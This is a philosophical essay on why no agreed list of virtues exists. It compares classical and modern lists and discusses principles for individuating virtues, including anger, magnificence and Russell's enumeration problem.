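# Why there is no agreed list of virtues, and what that means for virtue ethics

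## What virtues are, and the lists that have been drawn up

Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that treat good character as basic and explain other moral notions, such as right action, partly through it. Its main rivals are deontology, which starts from duties and rules, and consequentialism, which starts from the results of what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised May 2026) illustrates the difference with the example of somebody who plainly needs help. A consequentialist will point out that helping makes people better off, a deontologist that it follows a rule such as the Golden Rule, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. The approach goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in China. It faded in the nineteenth century, and English-speaking philosophers took it up again after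 Elizabeth Anscombe's 1958 article "Modern Moral Philosophy".

Calling an action charitable recommends it only if charity is a virtue. So virtue ethicists need to know which traits are virtues, and writers in their tradition have given many answers. Plato named four virtues in one dialogue and five in another. Benjamin Franklin named thirteen, including cleanliness.

### Virtue, practical wisdom and flourishing

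A virtue is an excellent trait of character, settled enough to shape what a person notices, feels, values and does. Philosophers call any lasting tendency to respond in a certain way a *disposition*, and many dispositions, such as a taste for tea, are neither virtues nor vices. A virtue such as honesty also involves more than a habit. A trader who never cheats because it would lose him customers acts honestly, but not out of honesty. An honest person treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong reason not to make it, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh that reason. She also prefers honest friends and colleagues, raises her children to be honest, and does not much enjoy stories in which the swindler wins. Honesty does not require her to be tactless and announce every truth she knows. Because the trait has so many parts, even ten truthful statements are weak evidence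 that a person has it.

Honesty also comes in degrees. Someone may be honest when a great deal is at stake and still be a little evasive about his family's origins. Two people may both admit a mistake, one readily and the other only after fighting the urge to hide it. Virtue ethicists who follow Aristotle credit the first with full virtue and the second with continence, or strength of will.

People sometimes say that a man is honest "to a fault", which is odd if honesty is an excellence. The usual reply is that such a man lacks practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek), the understanding that lets a person see how to act well in a given situation and do so. A truthful child who tells a guest exactly what she thinks of his present means no harm. She has what Aristotle called natural virtue, an undeveloped form of the adult trait, but she lacks experience of people and a sense of which facts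 matter most.

On this reply, someone who tells the truth stupidly or cruelly lacks the full virtue of honesty, so finding such a person is not enough to strike honesty off the list. But people could defend any other trait in the same way. An admirer of ruthlessness, for example, could insist that *true* ruthlessness is always wise. The reply therefore cannot show that a trait belongs on the list.

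Many virtue ethicists tie the virtues to flourishing (*eudaimonia*), which means living well as a human being. This is different from feeling happy, since a person can be wrong about whether she is flourishing, much as she can be wrong about whether she is healthy. On the standard view, virtuous activity is part of flourishing. An honest person's dealings with her friends are some of the good in her life, apart from anything they bring her later. Aristotle thought that flourishing also requires some luck, while the Stoics, a later Greek and Roman school, thought that virtue was enough. It is difficult to derive a list of virtues from the idea of flourishing because the idea already includes values. Two people who disagree about whether honesty matters more than wealth will probably also disagree about what a flourishing life looks like.

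The list of virtues matters most when someone is deciding what to do. Critics used to complain that virtue ethics offers no guidance about action. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading modern virtue ethicist, answered that it supplies "v-rules", which use virtue and vice words, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is dishonest". Each trait on the list brings its own rule, so if cunning replaced honesty, "do what is cunning" would become moral advice and "do what is honest" would lose its standing. A consequentialist can also list virtues, but she has an independent test, which is whether a trait yields good results. Virtue ethicists refuse to define virtue through something more fundamental, such as good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of which traits are virtues their version of the "justification problem". It adds, fairly, that deontologists must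 justify their choice of rules, and utilitarians their view that only well-being matters.

### Seven lists

The table below sets out seven lists. Two are Plato's, one from the *Republic* and one from the *Protagoras* (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). *The (number of the) virtues of the philosopher-rulers* (Moore, 2025) prints the key *Republic* passages beside parallels from other Greek works. Aristotle lists the moral virtues briefly in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* and discusses them at length in Books III to V. The Stoic list, which groups smaller virtues under four main ones, survives in an anthology that Stobaeus compiled in the fifth century CE. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas defends seven virtues in the *Summa Theologiae*. Four are cardinal, meaning basic virtues under which he groups others, and three are theological, which he held to come from God. Mencius,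 who developed Confucius's teaching in the fourth century BCE, lists four. Franklin lists thirteen in his *Autobiography*, as part of a plan for improving himself. The last column shows how each list treats honesty.

| Text | Virtues | Where honesty comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Plato, *Republic* 427e | Wisdom, courage, temperance, justice | Not on the list, though Book VI makes love of truth a mark of the philosopher |
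| Plato, *Protagoras* 349b | Wisdom, temperance, courage, justice, holiness | Not on the list |
| Aristotle, II.7 and III.6 to V | Courage, temperance, liberality (giving and taking money), magnificence (spending on a grand scale), pride, a nameless virtue concerned with small honours, good temper, friendliness, truthfulness, ready wit, justice | Truthfulness covers how people present themselves; keeping agreements falls under justice |
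| The Stoics, in Stobaeus | Wisdom (good sense, good calculation, quick-wittedness, discretion, resourcefulness); justice (piety, honesty, equity, fair dealing); courage (endurance, confidence, high-mindedness, cheerfulness, industriousness); temperance (good discipline, seemliness, modesty, self-control) | A part of justice |
| Aquinas, *Summa Theologiae* I-II, 61.2 and 62.3 | Prudence, justice, temperance, fortitude; faith, hope, charity | Not among the seven; he attaches truthfulness to justice |
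| Mencius, 2A6 | Benevolence, righteousness, propriety, wisdom | Not on the list |
| Franklin, *Autobiography* | Temperance, silence, order, resolution, frugality, industry, sincerity, justice, moderation, cleanliness, tranquillity, chastity, humility | Sincerity |

Justice is the most widely shared virtue. It is on every Western list, and Mencius's righteousness is at least closely related to it. Temperance is missing only from Mencius. Courage is missing from Mencius and from Franklin, whose nearest item is resolution. Franklin also leaves out wisdom, which looks absent from Aristotle's row because he treats it separately, among the intellectual virtues.

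These overlaps are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The Stoics knew Plato's four, and Aquinas inherited them through Cicero and the Church Fathers, so the three matching rows are closer to one independent source than to three. The wording also varies. Moore writes "discipline" where Lamb and W. D. Ross, Aristotle's translator, write "temperance", and "generosity" where Ross writes "magnificence". Even the same word can cover different things. Franklin's temperance concerns food and drink, and he lists chastity separately, whereas Aquinas treats chastity as a part of temperance.

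Several virtues appear on only one of these lists. Only Franklin lists silence, order and cleanliness, only Mencius lists propriety, and only Aquinas lists faith and hope. Only Aristotle includes wit in conversation and magnificence, the virtue of a man who equips a warship or a chorus for his city and does it tastefully. Aristotle says that a poor man cannot have magnificence. Love is missing from the Greek lists but comes first in the list Paul sent to the Galatians, which the Global Faculty Initiative, a Christian scholarly project, quotes as "love, joy, peace, patience, kindness, generosity, faithfulness, gentleness, and self-control". Of these nine, only self-control has an obvious counterpart among Plato's four virtues.

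A virtue's absence from a list may mean very little. Holiness, or piety, is one of the five virtues in the *Protagoras*. *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias*, a study of ancient and Byzantine commentary, notes that it drops out of the standard list from the *Republic* on. The Stoics then include it again as a part of justice, but nobody in this sequence had come to approve of impiety.

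Lists of virtues appear to conflict over pride and humility. Aristotle describes the proud man as one who thinks himself worthy of great things and is right about it, and he calls pride "a sort of crown of the virtues". He calls the man who claims less than he deserves "unduly humble", and thinks this fault both more common and worse than vanity. Franklin's list ends with humility, and his only instruction for it is to imitate Jesus and Socrates. The theologian John Stackhouse gives a medieval Christian list, made to answer the seven deadly sins, as chastity, temperance, charity, diligence, patience, kindness and humility. A careful reader could perhaps reconcile these views, since Aristotle is attacking a mistake about one's own worth and Franklin may have had something else in mind.

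### The reasons behind the lists

Plato introduces his four virtues in the *Republic* with hardly any argument. Socrates has described an imaginary city, and he says that if its founders have done their work properly, it is completely good, and so "clearly" wise, courageous, temperate and just. Moore distinguishes the inference that a good city has at least these four qualities from the inference that it has *only* these four. Socrates needs the stronger claim because he plans to find three of them in the city and identify justice as whatever remains, which would fail if goodness had a fifth part.

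Among the commentators Moore collects, Allan Bloom objected that nothing in the *Republic* establishes these four virtues and no others, and Paul Shorey thought Plato would have cheerfully admitted that the number was part of his "literary machinery". The commentators also disagree about whether the four were already traditional. It is hard to believe that Plato thought four was the final number, because his other lists are much looser. In the *Meno* a character lists courage, temperance, wisdom and magnificence "and a whole lot of others", and later in the *Republic* the philosopher's good qualities include gentleness, quickness to learn and a retentive memory.

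Aristotle defines a moral virtue as a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean "relative to us" that the person of practical wisdom would determine. Courage, for instance, lies between cowardice and rashness. He then turns to the particular virtues with the words "We may take these cases from our table", and goes through fear, bodily pleasure, money, honour, anger and social life. A reader can use the definition to find the right state within each of these areas, but not to work out which areas there are, or why money and honour get two virtues each while curiosity gets none. In the *Rhetoric* he gives a shorter list that leaves out truthfulness and wit and puts wisdom on the same footing as courage.

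The article *Utrum sit una tantum vera enumeratio virtutum moralium* (2024), whose Latin title means "whether there is only one true list of the moral virtues", reports the charge that virtue ethicists, including Aristotle, assume an account of the virtues "without argument". Aristotle warns that an account of conduct can only be an outline, and he says that the point of the inquiry is to become good. A rough list might serve that purpose well, but this is a better defence of the list's roughness than of the lack of argument for it.

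Aristotle does argue in one place, about virtues that had no name. Four of the virtues in Book IV were nameless in Greek: the right attitude to ordinary honours, the right attitude to anger, a pleasantness in company that resembles friendship without the affection, and truthfulness about oneself. He borrows or invents labels for three of them, though he admits that "good temper" leans too far towards never getting angry. He leaves the virtue concerned with ordinary honours nameless, but he argues that it exists. People sometimes praise a man for being ambitious and sometimes for being unambitious, so they evidently think that one can want honour too much or too little. So one can also want it as one should, and that state is a virtue even though nobody has a word for it. The two extremes, he says, "seem to dispute for its place" as if it were vacant.

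This is a good argument, and it shows that Aristotle was not just copying the moral vocabulary of his day. It also gives a reason to distrust any list based only on virtue words. English has few of these but very many vice words (*feckless*, *grudging*, *officious*), each of which points to a way of getting something right that may have no name. However, Aristotle says that going through these cases will help convince his readers that every virtue is a mean. If he uses the list to support this doctrine, he cannot also rely on the doctrine as his main evidence for the list.

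Aquinas and Mencius explain how they arrive at their virtues. Aquinas argues that reason can be in good order in itself, which is prudence, or can bring order to our dealings, which is justice, or to our passions. Passions can pull us towards what reason forbids, which calls for temperance, or hold us back from what reason requires, which calls for fortitude. This is a real derivation, but it yields four virtues because of how Aquinas divides the mind, and someone with a different theory of the mind would get a different number. Mencius argues that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and he finds the beginning of benevolence in that feeling. He traces righteousness to a sense of shame, propriety to deference, and wisdom to a sense of right and wrong, but gives no similar example for these three.

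### Four ways in which a list can be unsettled

Calling the list of virtues indeterminate can mean any of four things, which are easy to confuse. Most people have plain disagreement in mind. For example, Aristotle's list includes pride, while Franklin's includes humility.

A list may also be incomplete, even if everyone accepts what is on it. Franklin listed twelve virtues, then added humility after a Quaker friend told him that people generally thought him proud. Stackhouse complains that the traditional Christian lists of seven leave out gratitude and joy. *Virtues* (2016), a collection in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, describes curiosity and aesthetic good taste as "upstarts", and filial piety and female chastity as virtues that have gone out of style. If new virtues can be recognised later, nobody can say that a list is complete.

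There may be no fixed number of virtues, because the same good character can be divided in more than one way. Honesty is one virtue in ordinary English, but Aristotle splits it, treating truthfulness about oneself as a separate virtue and keeping agreements as part of justice. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether the five virtue names all refer to one thing, or to five things that are parts of virtue as eyes and nose are parts of a face. Plato has Protagoras answer that they are distinct parts, four of them much alike and courage very different, since plenty of brave men are unjust and ignorant. People could agree on every judgement about how to behave and still count the virtues differently. Franklin remarks that the catalogues he had read were longer or shorter because writers put more or fewer ideas under the same name, and he chose to use more names with fewer ideas under each.

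Some traits are borderline. Aristotle's example is shame. He denies that it is a virtue because it is more like a feeling than a state of character, as blushing shows, and because a good adult should have done nothing to be ashamed of. Yet he grants that we praise the young for it, that it is "conditionally a good thing", and that shamelessness is bad. Righteous indignation is also borderline. He includes it among the means in Book II and promises to come back to it, but never does. In their translation of Aristotle, Bartlett and Collins count eleven moral virtues on the contents page because they leave it out; including it would make twelve.

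A list can have one of these problems without the others. Everyone might agree that shame is a borderline case, which would make the list vague but not disputed. Or the list might be incomplete because everyone accepts the same seven virtues, all clear cases, and overlooks an eighth.

### What disagreement proves

Of the four, disagreement gets the most attention. It does not show that no list is correct, though people often think it does. When two lists contradict each other, at least one contains a mistake, but the other may be correct. Some nineteenth-century doctors were right about how cholera spread, even though others bitterly disagreed with them.

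Much of the variety in the table is not contradiction, because leaving a trait off a list does not mean denying that it is a virtue, especially when the lists were made for different purposes. Plato was describing a city. Franklin was planning a timetable in which each virtue got a week of close attention, so he could work through all thirteen four times a year. Silence might well deserve a week from a man who thought he talked too much, even if it is not one of the main excellences of human life.

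A sceptic who concludes from this disagreement that no list is correct needs a further premise. She might hold that careful people would have agreed by now if there were a correct list, or that the lists reflect only local custom. Alasdair MacIntyre based a large argument about history and culture on the differences between lists, while psychologists who report 24 widely valued character strengths have offered evidence of wider agreement. Either premise may be true, but it needs support beyond the seven lists in the table.

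Even short of that, disagreement weakens the case for a list. If Aristotle put pride on his list because it struck him as obviously admirable, and a medieval monk put humility on his for the same reason, then neither should be very confident, because each man's sense of the obvious counts against the other's. The weaker the argument for a list, the more the disagreement undermines it. Chappell (2015), in *Lists of the Virtues*, therefore asks what the basis for a list might be, and considers possible answers from Plato, Aristotle and the New Testament to modern philosophers such as Hursthouse and MacIntyre. Anyone who defends one list has to justify including pride, say, and leaving out humility, with a reason that someone brought up on the other list could weigh.

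## How one virtue is told apart from another

To argue about whether pride belongs on a list of virtues, people must already agree that pride is one trait and know roughly what it includes. Aristotle described two virtues concerned with honour, but another writer might have counted them as one. A principle of *individuation* is a rule for deciding whether two names stand for two virtues or the same one.

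In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks Meno, a young aristocrat, what virtue is. Meno readily answers that a man's virtue is to manage his city's affairs, helping his friends and harming his enemies, while a woman's is to keep house well and obey her husband. Children, old men, free men and slaves each have their own. Socrates replies that he was looking for one virtue and has found "a whole swarm". If he had asked what a bee is, it would not have helped to hear that there are many kinds, since bees do not differ from each other in being bees.

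Meno's rule is to count one virtue for each activity and time of life. Socrates objects that nobody can manage a city or a household well without doing so temperately and justly. So the man and the woman need the same two qualities, and so do the child and the old man. This argument shows that anyone who counts by roles will count the same justice several times. It does not prove that a role never calls for anything extra, and Meno says he feels that virtue is somehow unlike health or strength, which are the same in everybody.

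Meno then says that justice is virtue, and Socrates asks whether he means virtue or *a* virtue, as roundness is a figure but not the only one. Meno responds with his open-ended list of courage, temperance and the rest. He is now sorting by qualities of character, as nearly every later list does, instead of by kinds of people. Socrates is still dissatisfied because he wants to know what all these qualities have in common. An answer would explain why courage is a virtue, but not why it is a different virtue from justice.

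### One virtue or many

Socrates may have thought that the virtues are all the same thing. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he asks whether they are like the parts of a face or like pieces of gold, which differ only in size. Protagoras chooses the face, and Socrates argues against him one pair of virtues at a time. He says that folly is the opposite of wisdom, and also of temperance, since people who behave foolishly are not behaving temperately. He adds that a thing has only one opposite, so wisdom and temperance should be the same. This is not a good argument. Aristotle would say that courage has two opposites, cowardice and rashness, and "folly" may mean stupidity in one premise and lack of restraint in the other.

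Plato's *Laches* contains a better argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus (c. 280—207 B.C.E.)* sets out. Courage is knowledge of what ought to inspire fear and what ought to inspire confidence. Evils inspire fear and goods inspire confidence, so courage is knowledge of good and evil. If similar arguments work for temperance and justice, then every virtue is the same knowledge.

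The claim that the virtues are one thing is easily confused with the weaker claim that whoever has one virtue has them all. *The unity of the virtues in Aristotle, in Alexander of Aphrodisias* attributes this distinction to the scholar Gregory Vlastos. The weaker claim does not change how many virtues there are, just as hearts and kidneys are different organs even though every animal with a heart also has kidneys. Vlastos thought that Socrates was in effect making only the weaker claim. Cooper (1998) disagrees in *The Unity of Virtue*, arguing that something about the virtues themselves would have to explain why they always occur together.

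The early Stoics took up the dispute in the third century BCE. Ariston of Chios held that there is just one virtue, knowledge of good and bad, which goes by different names depending on what a person applies it to. In an ancient illustration that Cooper reports, a man calls the same drachma "the fare" when he pays it to a ship's master and "rent" or "taxes" when he pays it to someone else. Two modern historians, A. A. Long and David Sedley, object that Ariston could not explain why we call a man courageous when he faces no danger. Cooper replies that sight is still the power to see pale things when the eyes are shut, so Ariston could say that a courageous man keeps his capacity to deal with danger even when there is none.

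A worse problem is that Ariston's definition is circular. The Stoics held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil, so "knowledge of good and bad" means knowledge of virtue and vice, which doesn't explain what a virtuous person knows. Dentsoras (2020), in *Carving Up Virtue*, argues that Zeno, the founder of the school, and his successors avoided the circle by adding knowledge of "indifferents", things such as health and money that the Stoics counted as neither good nor bad. They could then also distinguish the virtues by what each one is knowledge about.

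In *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, his catalogue of Stoic contradictions, Plutarch accused Zeno of contradicting himself about the virtues. Zeno had called them different though inseparable, but then defined courage as prudence in carrying things out and justice as prudence in distributing. These definitions seemed to Plutarch to reduce the virtues to one, as Ariston had done. He complained that Chrysippus, a later head of the school, blamed Ariston for this view but excused Zeno.

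Chrysippus held that each virtue has its own distinctive quality. Plutarch mocked him for producing what Plato had called a "swarm" of virtues. If "brave" gives us bravery, then "charming" must give us charmingness and "great" greatness, and philosophy fills up with ugly new nouns. Plutarch was hostile to Chrysippus, but his joke does count against anyone who adds a new virtue for every adjective of praise. As Sharpe describes in *Forty-Four Stoic Virtues*, the Stoics kept some order among their many virtues by placing most of them under the usual four. Chrysippus also thought that a good person always acts from all the virtues at once, although she acts *courageously* only when something threatens her.

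Ariston counted a single virtue and Chrysippus counted dozens, but it is hard to find a case in which they would have disagreed about who was virtuous. Protagoras, by contrast, thinks that many men are brave but unjust. If he is right, courage and justice cannot be the same thing.

### Areas of life and difficulties

Most later philosophers have at least agreed with Protagoras that there are several virtues, and they have offered different rules for telling them apart. Two examples from Aristotle help to compare these rules. He had two virtues for giving away money, liberality and magnificence, and one for anger, good temper.

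Aristotle distinguishes virtues mainly by the area of life each concerns. Cooper says that he does so "with a vengeance": temperance is for food, drink and sex, courage for war and similar dangers, and good temper for insults and one's own dignity. Martha Nussbaum later used such areas to argue against relativism about the virtues. Aristotle's rule is easy to apply when a situation falls within one area, but often a situation involves several. A man whose business partner cheats him and then laughs at him faces problems of money, justice and anger at once. The rule also doesn't explain why he divides money into two areas, with generosity for ordinary sums and magnificence for large ones.

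In *How The Moral Virtues Differ From One Another*, a question from the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas tries to provide a way to tell virtues apart. He first considers the objection that, since prudence alone directs all moral action, one virtue should be enough for the desires it directs. He answers that desires receive reason's direction in different ways, much as the sun, he believed, produces different animals from different kinds of rotting matter. He therefore distinguishes virtues by how their objects relate to reason.

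He first separates virtues concerned with outward dealings from those concerned with passions. A sale is fair or unfair whatever the seller feels about it, so justice is concerned with the dealing itself. With food or danger, the person's inner state matters most. One act can go wrong in both ways. A man who hits somebody in a rage acts unjustly by striking him and fails in gentleness by being too angry.

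Aquinas then divides up the passions but does not give each its own virtue. Fear and daring are contraries with a single mean between them, so fortitude covers both. Love, desire and pleasure are stages of one movement towards the same good, so temperance covers all three. Anger is a response to a harm that one wants to overcome. This is different from facing a danger or hoping for something difficult, so anger has its own virtue, meekness.

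He says there is no virtue where there is little difficulty. The pleasures of food and sex are strong enough to trouble reason, but those of sight, hearing and smell are mild, so people need no special virtue to moderate a pleasure such as listening to birdsong. Difficulty also explains why there are two virtues for money and two for honour. Liberality deals with money simply as something we like, while magnificence deals with it as something hard to get. The two virtues for honour differ in the same way.

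Aquinas uses these distinctions to arrive at ten virtues concerned with passions, and justice makes eleven. These are the virtues he found in Aristotle, so he was probably looking for reasons to fit a list he already had. The fit is not perfect. Aristotle's magnificent man has plenty of money, and his difficulty is spending it with taste. In the same discussion, Aquinas also distinguishes religion, piety and gratitude as separate virtues, which concern what we owe to God, to parents and country, and to benefactors. Counting these separately would bring the total to more than eleven.

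Philippa Foot adopted the idea that virtue is about what is difficult, without the medieval psychology. In "Virtues and Vices" (1978) she described the virtues as *correctives*, each needed where people face a temptation or lack a motive they ought to have. She thought industriousness is a virtue only because idleness tempts us, and humility only because people tend to think too well of themselves. She also thought there would be no general virtue of benevolence if we cared about other people's good as much as our own.

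On Foot's account, we count virtues by counting the human weaknesses they correct, and it is not obvious how to count those. People fly into rages, sulk for days, plan revenge, and put up with treatment they should resent. Putting up with bad treatment seems to need a different corrective from rage, so there may be two virtues for anger, one that restrains it and one that arouses it. Sulking and planning revenge might be further weaknesses, or they might be the same weakness as rage in more patient people. Foot's account explains well why we need virtues, but we can't get a number from it until we decide how finely to divide our faults.

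The dissertation *A Thomistic principle of virtue individuation* says that few philosophers pay much attention to how virtues are told apart, and criticises contemporary moral philosophers for counting them haphazardly. It argues that a good rule for this should be flexible but sparing, and should follow from some view of human nature. It models its rule on Aquinas, whom it reads as separating virtues by their *subject* (the power of the soul that the virtue improves), their *object* (what the virtue is about) and their *mode* (how the virtue works, for instance by holding back or by urging on).

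These three criteria can give different results. Aquinas gives anger its own virtue, meekness, when he sorts virtues by object, but later in the *Summa* he places meekness under temperance because both work by restraint. He also distinguishes two kinds of temperance about the same food. Ordinary temperance means eating so as to stay healthy and think clearly, while the temperance that God gives may require fasting. An atheist has no reason to count the second kind. So if a rule for telling virtues apart depends on a theory of human nature, people who reject the theory can also reject the count.

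### Reasons, motives and profiles

Daniel Russell, in *Practical Intelligence and the Virtues* (2009), finds it puzzling that Aristotle lists magnificence beside generosity after saying that every magnificent man is generous. Russell proposes to tell virtues apart by their characteristic reasons, the considerations on which a person with the virtue typically acts. In an example from *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations*, a review of the book, the magnificent man thinks "I am a river to my people", and the generous man thinks "I like to help when I can". Since the first reason entails the second, magnificence is a specialised form of generosity and not a further basic virtue. Russell's larger aim is to solve what he calls the enumeration problem, in which the number of virtues grows without end.

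This rule provides an answer to Protagoras. Russell argues that we should not infer the boundaries between virtues from the pattern in which they develop, because virtues develop "in a spotty and uneven way in every person". On this view, kindness to friends and kindness to strangers are not two virtues just because many people have the first without the second. Similarly, adding without carrying digits is not a separate branch of mathematics just because children learn to do it first.

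The difficulty is saying what a person's reason is. A woman drives her brother to hospital. Her reason might be that he needs help, or that he is her brother and needs help. The second entails the first, so family loyalty would become a special form of kindness, and many people would think this leaves out what is distinctive about it. Russell's defenders could answer that his being her brother is a separate reason, which would count even if someone else were free to drive him. That seems right, but it means we must know which reasons are basic before we can use them to count virtues.

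Robert Adams, in *A Theory of Virtue* (2006), divides virtues differently, into *motivational* and *structural* ones. Motivational virtues consist in caring about something good. Benevolence, for example, is caring about other people's welfare. Structural virtues, such as courage, patience and self-control, consist in the strength to govern oneself according to whatever one cares about, and they have no particular motive of their own. A woman may need courage to face danger for her children, for her country or to publish an unwelcome truth. On this division, generosity is motivational, and magnificence seems to be the same motive combined with good taste and more money. Good temper is harder to place, because it seems to involve both caring about the right things and controlling oneself.

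In *Virtue Ethics: A Pluralistic View* (2003), Christine Swanton distinguishes virtues by a four-part profile rather than a single feature. The *field* is the range of things the virtue is concerned with, such as dangers or bodily pleasures. The *mode* is the way of responding to them, which may be to promote, honour, respect, love or create something. The *basis* is whatever calls for that response: a thing's value, a person's status, a bond between people, or somebody's good. The *target* is what the virtue aims at.

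On Swanton's profile, a loan to a needy stranger and a loan to a needy brother have the same field and much the same target, but the basis of the second includes a bond. Magnificence also looks more independent of generosity than it did on Russell's rule, since the man who pays for a city's chorus is partly trying to create something fine, and the generous man need not be. The profile captures differences that simpler rules miss, but it does not specify how much difference makes a new virtue. If any variation in any of the four parts were enough, the result would again be Plutarch's swarm of virtues.

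### Anger

Aristotle describes the good-tempered man as one who is angry at the right things and with the right people, in the right way and for the right length of time. In *Anger and the virtues* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*), West (2016) argues that if good temper is a single virtue, it is made up of aspects of several others. He sorts the virtues that bear on anger into three categories: those that can dispose a person to anger, those that delay, mitigate and qualify it, and those needed when controlling anger takes effort.

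An invented case shows what each category does. A foreman blames an apprentice for his own mistake, and her friend hears about it. The friend's sense of justice and her affection for the apprentice make her angry, and without them she would have no reason to be. She is humble enough to know that she has heard only one side, so she waits and asks what happened. When she learns that the foreman had spent the night at his father's bedside, compassion softens her anger without removing it, and if he apologises she may forgive him. But she is still furious when she walks into his office, and she needs self-control to keep her voice down.

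Justice, affection, humility, compassion, forgiveness and self-control together explain everything the friend felt and did. Someone who watched all this might well say that she has a good temper, but it is hard to see what that would add to the explanation. Good temper, if we keep the name, is the part of each of these virtues that deals with anger. West speaks of *aspects* of other virtues, rather than whole virtues, because justice, for example, also governs how she divides a restaurant bill when nobody is angry.

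Some philosophers still assign anger to a single virtue. In *A Study of Virtuous and Vicious Anger*, Cogley calls this virtue patience and judges it by anger's three functions, which are appraising a situation, motivating action, and communicating to others. He criticises rival accounts for considering only one of these functions. A man may be right that somebody has wronged him, for instance, but express his anger in a way that tells others nothing.

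A defender of the single virtue could build on this by arguing that the appraisal, the motive and the expression have to fit together, and that making them fit may be an achievement of its own. Perhaps a person could be just, compassionate and self-controlled, and still always drop the angry tone a minute too late. West's side can reply that co-ordinating the other virtues is the job of practical wisdom, and that we do not need a new virtue for each area in which it does this. The reply is persuasive, but the same reasoning could be used against virtues other than good temper. A soldier's courage in battle might turn out to consist of loyalty, self-control and a sound judgement of risks, and then Aristotle's areas would begin to look like situations that call for several virtues rather than areas with a distinct virtue each.

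West thinks his analysis has practical implications for cultivating character. It might, for example, help us advise two men who lose their tempers for different reasons. One is vain and hears insults everywhere, while the other judges insults accurately but cannot hold his tongue. It would be correct to tell both to be better tempered, but the first needs humility and the second needs practice in self-control.

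The table compares how the rules apply to the two examples. The entries for Foot, Adams and Swanton, and the entry for Russell on anger, show what their rules seem to imply.

| Rule | Giving money | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Area of life (Aristotle) | Two virtues, liberality and magnificence | One, good temper |
| Relation to reason, where there is difficulty (Aquinas) | Two, for money as liked and money as hard to get | One, meekness, which he also ranks under temperance |
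| Human weakness (Foot) | One against stinginess, perhaps another against waste | Perhaps two, against rage and against meek submission |
| Characteristic reason (Russell) | One, with magnificence as a special form | Several, since fairness, need and an apology are different reasons |
| Motive or self-management (Adams) | One, generosity | At least two, a motive such as concern for justice and a strength such as self-control |
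| Four-part profile (Swanton) | Probably two | Probably several, with different bases |

### Whether one rule is correct

The best case for a single correct rule for telling virtues apart is that virtues are real features of people's minds. Russell insists that they are, calling them "nexuses of emotions, desires, goals, and values". If a woman's honesty about money and her honesty in conversation come from the same commitment, then they are one virtue in her, however we choose to talk about them. But it is hard to know what evidence would settle the matter in general. The obvious evidence that two traits are distinct is that some people have one without the other, but Russell has argued that such gaps may show only how far a person has developed. A real mind can also have more than one kind of structure, so there may be more than one correct way to divide it into virtues, just as an anatomist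 and a butcher divide the same cow differently.

It seems likely that several rules are acceptable and that the best one depends partly on the purpose. Adams's division helps explain how a bad man can seem to have some good qualities. West's categories are more useful to someone with a bad temper, and Aristotle's areas to someone who wants to survey a whole life without missing anything large. But not every rule is acceptable. Meno's rule counts the same justice repeatedly, and a rule that follows adjectives will count charmingness as a virtue. A rule that merges virtues can also lose something. Aristotle kept truthfulness about oneself separate from justice, and a man who boasts to strangers on a ship may cheat nobody. If we fold truthfulness into justice and then say that his boasting is no fault because nobody lost by it, we have changed our view of how to live as well as the number of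 virtues we count.

One way to test whether two lists of different lengths really disagree is to check whether someone using the shorter list would judge the cases that the longer one was made for in the same way. If she would, then whether there are four virtues or eleven depends on how finely they are divided, like the number of colours in a rainbow, and the length of a list is no evidence for or against it.

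The same method helps with complaints that a list is incomplete, such as Stackhouse's about gratitude and joy. Aquinas, who defended a list of seven, accounted for gratitude by grouping it with the virtues that resemble justice because they involve giving others what they are owed. He considered joy an effect of charity rather than a virtue, so anyone who wants to add it has to argue that he was mistaken.

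## Whether the number of virtues has a limit

Philosophers who do not group virtues together, as Aquinas grouped gratitude with justice, have no obvious place to stop adding to the list. Rachana Kamtekar, for example, noted that social psychologists had found that some features of situations, such as the group around people and the time they have, strongly influence what they do. She suggested that there might be a virtue of taking proper account of other people's judgements for the first, and a virtue of appropriate punctuality for the second. Both suggestions are sensible, but if these two features can each have a virtue, many others might too.

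### The enumeration problem

Daniel Russell thinks that this growth threatens the whole idea of a virtuous person. He calls the threat the *enumeration problem*. Mark Alfano quotes the main steps in *Virtues, Intelligences, and Situations*, his review of Russell's book, and they fit together roughly like this:

1. A person is virtuous overall only if she measures up to all the virtues, and an action is virtuous overall only if it is consistent with all of them.
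2. Each new kind of situation that makes distinctive demands on people calls for a virtue of its own.
3. There are countless such situations.
4. So there are countless virtues.
5. A finite person cannot stand in any relation to infinitely many virtues.
6. So the idea of being virtuous overall makes no sense.

The conclusion would matter a good deal, because people often want to say that somebody is a good person, not just that she is generous or brave. Some virtue ethicists also define right action in terms of overall virtue.

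"Countless" in steps 3 and 4 could mean infinite, or only that there is no last virtue. The second meaning is easier to defend, because human beings have met only a finite number of situations so far. But even then, a person might stop being virtuous overall without changing. If mobile phones brought a new virtue with them, for example, a woman who was virtuous overall in 1980 might no longer have been so a few decades later, because the list had grown.

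Russell's solution is to reject step 2. He thinks a new situation usually calls for an old virtue, applied in a new way. He therefore revives the idea of cardinal virtues, and his main example is magnificence.

### Magnificence as a kind of generosity

Russell's test of characteristic reasons puts magnificence under generosity. To speak of magnificence, he writes, is "still, in one very important sense, to speak of generosity". The magnificent man also has a skill. Aristotle compares him to an expert craftsman because he can see what spending suits a festival or a warship. Someone who has only lent small sums to his neighbours would have to learn this skill, but would not have to start caring about anything new.

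If Russell is right, specialised virtues can multiply without harm. We could recognise one virtue for choosing presents and another for endowing libraries, and a generous person would already have the basic virtue behind both. To be virtuous overall, she needs the cardinal virtues and enough practical wisdom to apply them to the situations she meets.

The ranking also helps with Aristotle's remark that a poor man cannot be magnificent. If every virtue counted separately, no poor man could be virtuous overall. Russell, in *Aristotle's Virtues of Greatness*, argues that some virtues belong only to certain groups because only their members get the occasion to develop and use them, and that saying so is not elitist. A generous poor man can have the concern for others that makes magnificence admirable, even though he lacks the occasion for it.

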